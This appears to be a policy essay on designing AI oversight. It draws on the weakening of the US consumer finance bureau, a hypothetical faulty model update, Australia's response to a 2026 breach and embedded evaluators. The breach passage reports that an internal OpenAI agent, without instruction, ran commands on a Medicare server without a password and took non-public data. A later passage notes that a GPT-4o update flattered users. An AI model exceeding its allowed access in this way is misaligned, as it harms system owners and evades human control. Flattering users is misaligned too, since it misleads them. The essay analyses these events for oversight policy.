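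An earlier Wells Fargo case is a better test of detection. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. The *Los Angeles Times* described the sales pressure in 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015. In September 2016 the bureau, the city and the bank's long-established supervisor, the OCC, announced penalties totalling $185 million. The OCC later admitted that its examiners had known of 700 whistleblower complaints as early as 2010. It had failed to follow up on that warning, and the bureau, the newer supervisor, acted only after the newspaper and the city had made the problem public.

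The bureau's clear mandate probably mattered more than its newness. Protecting borrowers was its managers' whole job, so they couldn't neglect borrowers in favour of interest rates or bank solvency. This narrow focus also made the bureau an easy target, because a government that wanted less consumer protection knew which agency to cut.

### How the bureau's protections failed

Congress expected political attacks on the bureau and protected it in two ways. The Federal Reserve funded it, up to a fixed cap, so lawmakers couldn't cut its funding through the annual budget. Its director served a five-year term, and the president could dismiss the director only for serious failings such as neglect of duty.

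In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the limit on dismissing the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so a president could replace the director at will. In 2024 it upheld the bureau's funding arrangement by seven votes to two, but the arrangement protected the bureau much less than its designers had hoped. It guarded against lawmakers who refused to fund the bureau, but still relied on the director to request the money from the Federal Reserve. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the director, Rohit Chopra. Russell Vought, who soon became acting director, told employees to stop nearly all work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau didn't need its next payment.

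In April 2025 the leaders of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told staff to cut examinations by half and tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of about 1,700 employees. A federal judge blocked the dismissals while unions and other groups challenged them. The bureau dropped many of its lawsuits, including one accusing Capital One of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest. In July Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, to 6.5 percent.

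The fight over funding continued into 2026. The administration argued that the Fed had no profits to pay the bureau with, but a judge rejected that argument at the end of 2025, and in January Vought requested $145 million. Even if a court order kept the bureau open and its employees on the payroll, managers could still decline to bring cases.

Political support seems to have mattered more in all this than the bureau's youth. The administration also dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which dated from 1961. Bank supervisors lost staff and some of their independence in the same period, but banks need a working supervisor to approve mergers and charters. Few companies depended on the consumer bureau for anything they wanted.

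An AI agency might be stronger if developers needed its approval to sell their models, though developers would then have more reason to try to influence it. A testing laboratory without this power would be easier to close. Protected funding, like the developers' payments that support New York's AI office, would still help prevent gradual neglect.

Replacing a single director with a commission might slow a sudden reversal, but it wouldn't guarantee independence. In March 2025, Trump also dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission.

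The consumer bureau's record is a poorer guide to the most serious AI risks. A regulator can calculate how much a bank overcharged each customer and order refunds years later, but refunds would not repair the damage from an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

New York took up some of the work the bureau abandoned. In May 2025, less than three months after the bureau dropped its case against Capital One, the state's attorney general brought a similar one under state and federal law. State enforcers could back up federal oversight of AI in the same way, but only if Congress leaves them the power.

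## When one AI model is used in many sectors

Most of the regulators described so far oversee a single industry. A general-purpose model can be used in dozens of industries, so one bad update can cause trouble in all of them at the same time.

### One bad update, three customers

Suppose an American developer updates its model on a Monday night. The new version is faster and does better on most tests, but when it summarises a long document it sometimes drops an exception. By Tuesday, three organisations are using it:

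- A hospital uses it to summarise patients' records. One summary says that a patient can take any antibiotic, but the record said "except penicillin".
- A bank uses it to answer customers' questions. It tells a borrower that she can repay her loan early for free, but the contract charges a fee in the first two years.
- A military headquarters uses it in a planning tool. It describes a warehouse as empty, but the original report said "except for families sheltering at the north end".

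| | Hospital | Bank | Military headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the first sign | A doctor or pharmacist who knows the patient | A borrower who has to pay the fee | An analyst who has read the original report |
| Who hears about it | The software vendor, and perhaps the FDA | The complaints team, and later perhaps an examiner | The office that runs the tool, probably in secret |
| Who can stop the local use | The hospital | The bank or its supervisor | The commander or the Pentagon |
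| Who answers for harm | The hospital and its clinicians | The bank | Possibly nobody, if the commander had no reason to doubt the tool |

The FDA might never hear about the penicillin, because Congress has taken much record-keeping software out of its remit.

None of these people has a reason to contact the other two, and each sees only a few more mistakes than usual. Suppose the hospital checks 200 summaries a week and normally finds two serious errors. The update doubles the error rate, so it now finds four on average. Even without the update, chance would produce four or more in about one week in seven, so a sensible manager might not react. If 50 organisations with the same figures pooled a week's results, they would expect 100 errors and find about 200, which chance would almost never produce.

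The developer is the only organisation connected to all three customers, but it may not see the pattern either. Hospitals and banks often forbid suppliers to read their data, and a tool on a classified network may send no data back to the developer. CAISI could test the new version if the developer offered it, but its tests concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, so they would probably miss this flaw.

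No American regulator clearly has the power to order the developer to fix the model. The FDA has authority mainly over the device maker, and bank supervisors can examine some vendors but mostly act through the bank. The Pentagon could use its contract to seek a fix. In Europe, the AI Office can order changes to a model, but it would first have to show that the developer had broken the AI Act or that the flaw posed a systemic risk.

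The developer would probably reverse the update once enough customers complained. In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of its release because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. No regulator ordered the withdrawal. The company later said some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off before release. The flattery was obvious to millions of people, but a reader can't notice a missing exception without checking the original document.

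The fix might also reach the customers at different times. Under the June presidential memorandum on military AI, the developer may need the Pentagon's permission to change the model in the planning tool. The hospital could have a working version by Thursday while the headquarters waits for weeks.

The organisation closest to the victim would usually have to pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An American court would probably treat the bank similarly. The bank could try to recover the money from the developer, but suppliers' contracts often cap their liability. The developer might therefore pay the least, even though it was in the best position to prevent all three failures.

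### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government health body, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password and retrieved both public and non-public data. The government says the agent did not reach anyone's medical or bank records.

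The news took 93 days to reach the prime minister's office, and the delay had three parts:

- **55 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.** Its security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs.
- **29 days before OpenAI told Australia.** The company says it had wanted to finish its investigation first, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).
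- **9 days inside the Australian government.** OpenAI's email went to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email the next afternoon.

A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the second part of the delay. Under a 72-hour rule like New York's, counted from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But the longest part came before OpenAI had noticed anything, and a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about.

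| Organisation | Duty at the time | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No Australian law clearly required it to report this breach | Emailed after 84 days |
| Services Australia | Protect its own systems and report cyber incidents | Learned of the breach from OpenAI; told the Signals Directorate on 15 September |
| Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency | Help other agencies respond to attacks | Depended on Services Australia to tell it |
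| AI Safety Institute | Monitor and test AI and share its findings | Heard nine days after the email |

OpenAI's duties are the hardest to determine. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The law firm Sparke Helmore, writing about similar incidents in July, explains that a prosecutor would have to prove that a person intended the unauthorised access, which is difficult when an AI model acts on its own.

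Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information, but the agent took statistics. A proposal to strengthen reporting is also limited to certain kinds of data. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the agency could gain the power to make other organisations quickly disclose breaches that involve government identifiers, such as Medicare numbers, but no Medicare numbers appear to have leaked in this case.

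The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found fault with Australia's own procedures, which work well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. OpenAI's email described a security flaw, so it went to the people who fix such flaws, and they started fixing it. Officials were slow to ask what it meant that a company's AI agent had found and used the flaw without being told to.

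### What Australia proposes

Before the breach, Australia had mostly chosen to extend existing institutions. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* describes a policy under which existing regulators stayed responsible for AI in their own fields and the new AI Safety Institute would give them information. Pearlman's *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) quotes Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, as saying that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models".

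There had been signs that sector regulators would need help. The Therapeutic Goods Administration's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) suggested that economy-wide safeguards might fill gaps in health law. In April, the supervisor of banks and insurers criticised firms for relying too heavily on outside AI vendors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026). The supervisor could penalise a bank for that, but it had much less authority over the vendor.

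On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that breach security duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents to the government quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

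The government is also considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" harm by an AI model. A prosecutor would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable steps, not that somebody intended the harm. The offence fits the Medicare case much better than existing computer-crime law does. But much would depend on what counts as reasonable, and a company could argue that nobody can closely watch billions of test runs.

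The proposal is a combined design, and it sensibly gives the testers' findings to a body that can impose penalties. It is less clear how the plan would be staffed, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the experts were.

Australia may also find it hard to be strict with companies it wants to attract. PM&C recommends encouraging frontier developers to set up research and training in Australia, to give the government more leverage over them. A company with an Australian office is easier to summon, but it can also threaten to close that office if it objects to how it is regulated.

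### A common minimum for every sector

The most detailed American plan for a combined design came in 2024 from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president. It recommended that each sector keep its own rules while the federal government built a central capacity to support them. This amounts to a "baseline plus" approach, in which every sector would follow the same minimum rules and each regulator would add what its field needed.

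Wiley Connect's *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*, a law firm's summary, lists the jobs to be done centrally. These include certifying auditors and keeping a national register of high-risk AI uses, a database of incidents, and a register of audits. The government would also review some high-risk systems or models before release.

In the three-customer example, if the register recorded suppliers, it could show that the hospital and the bank depended on the same model. The database could show that both started losing exceptions in the same week. The FDA and the OCC would still decide how many errors are too many in a patient summary or a conversation about a loan. The military tool would probably stay outside the system because its incident reports would be secret, unless someone with a security clearance compared them with the civilian reports.

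The main objection to a central AI database is that it would duplicate existing reporting rules. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. A central database could easily add another, and the hospital would then have to report the missing penicillin warning twice. A single form sent to both the central body and the sector regulator would solve most of this problem, if the two could agree on what counts as an incident.

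NTIA could only recommend the plan, and some regulators might also need new powers to do their part. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that NTIA acknowledged some agencies might lack the legal authority to demand documents and disclosures about AI systems.

### Private auditors with a government licence

The unfinished Great American AI Act would have CAISI license private firms to audit developers, much as under the FRONTIER Act.

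Private firms can pay the salaries that CAISI can't, so they could do the audits, and CAISI could use its few experts to check their work. If an auditor hid serious flaws in all ten of its audits, and each audit had a one-in-ten chance of a recheck, CAISI would have about a 65 percent chance of rechecking at least one. If the penalty was the loss of its licence, the auditor would be taking a large risk.

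An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may want to keep the developer happy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence of this from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment, the researchers changed this arrangement for a random half of the factories by assigning the auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

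The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of central payment. A second inspector can also easily remeasure a chimney, while two honest, competent testers may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Still, Congress could copy the main features by having developers pay into a fund and letting CAISI choose the auditor. This would be harder with only two or three licensed firms, because CAISI would have little choice and could hardly withdraw a licence.

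A licence also doesn't settle who must act when an audit finds problems. If the auditor reports to CAISI, which has no power to delay a release, the audit could be a more expensive version of existing testing.

### Sharing reports and staff

A shared database depends on companies being willing to admit mistakes. PM&C suggests legal protection for developers that promptly disclose incidents and near misses. This protection would be similar to Australia's "limited use" rules for cyber reports, which restrict what the government can do with the information a company provides.

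American aviation has used a related arrangement since 1976. Pilots send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it has learned. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish pilots, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA is well suited to collecting the reports because it has no power over pilots' licences.

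The AI Security and Innovation Act would protect developers too much, because regulators couldn't act on what a developer tells CAISI. A better rule would protect the developer from a penalty based on its own report, but still let a regulator order a fix. In the three-customer example, the developer could admit the flaw without being fined, and the FDA could still warn hospitals that day.

This kind of protection also makes responsibility less clear. A central body may assume the sector regulator will act on a report, while the regulator assumes the central body is dealing with the developer. The law should therefore name one of them as the lead for each incident. The central body should probably lead on the faulty update, because the flaw is in the model. A sector regulator should lead when only one industry's use of the model has gone wrong.

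Secondments, in which an employee works temporarily for another organisation, can also connect these bodies. PM&C recommends exploring them with frontier developers, but an engineer who expects to return to OpenAI in a year has a reason to avoid antagonising the company.

This is less of a problem when an AI institute seconds staff to a sector regulator. A tester from CAISI could spend six months with the FDA's device reviewers and learn what a dangerous error looks like in a hospital. The tester would take much of that knowledge with them when they left, so the FDA would still need some permanent specialists.

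### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, two AI developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it was giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers agreements with METR and three other organizations: Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive people; Transluce, which builds tools for studying how models behave; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models.

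Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | A legal right to inspect the bank |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Findings stay confidential |
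| Company's consent | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Power to demand a fix | None | None | Supervisors have it |

METR has weaker powers than a bank examiner but can tell the public much more. On paper, its terms at Anthropic also look better than the assessors' terms at OpenAI, because a broad view of the company makes it easier to find unexpected problems. An assessor with a fixed scope might never see the team that has the problem. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

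METR's earlier work shows how an evaluator can handle secrets. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside four companies. Developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning. METR told readers that, except where it noted otherwise, the report's redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check this, but METR's reputation would suffer if it turned out to be false.

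METR has also been open about changing its mind. In a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) published both its original and updated opinions, with an appendix explaining the differences. METR reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it also drew on evidence from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

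The evaluators have their own conflicts of interest. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. Goodfire is a commercial company, and Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in it in 2025. Even an evaluator that takes no money needs the developer's permission to continue, and it could lose the access that makes its work valuable if it writes a harsh report.

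Few people can do this job. The six at Anthropic are a large share of METR's small staff, and METR now works inside OpenAI too. Six people also can't read billions of test runs. They might have caught the Medicare agent sooner by checking how OpenAI monitored its tests, but probably not by finding that run themselves.

British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in UK law. A statute could turn the access that companies now grant evaluators voluntarily into a right. A company then couldn't remove an evaluator for publishing unfavourable findings, though someone would still have to act on those findings.

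US transport law partly addresses that last problem by requiring the Department of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to NTSB safety recommendations, and to give its reasons if it refuses one. Congress could require the same of developers and regulators when an evaluator reports a serious flaw. The deadline would need to be shorter, because a developer might replace a model in six weeks. A regulator could reasonably answer a report about missing drug warnings within a few days.
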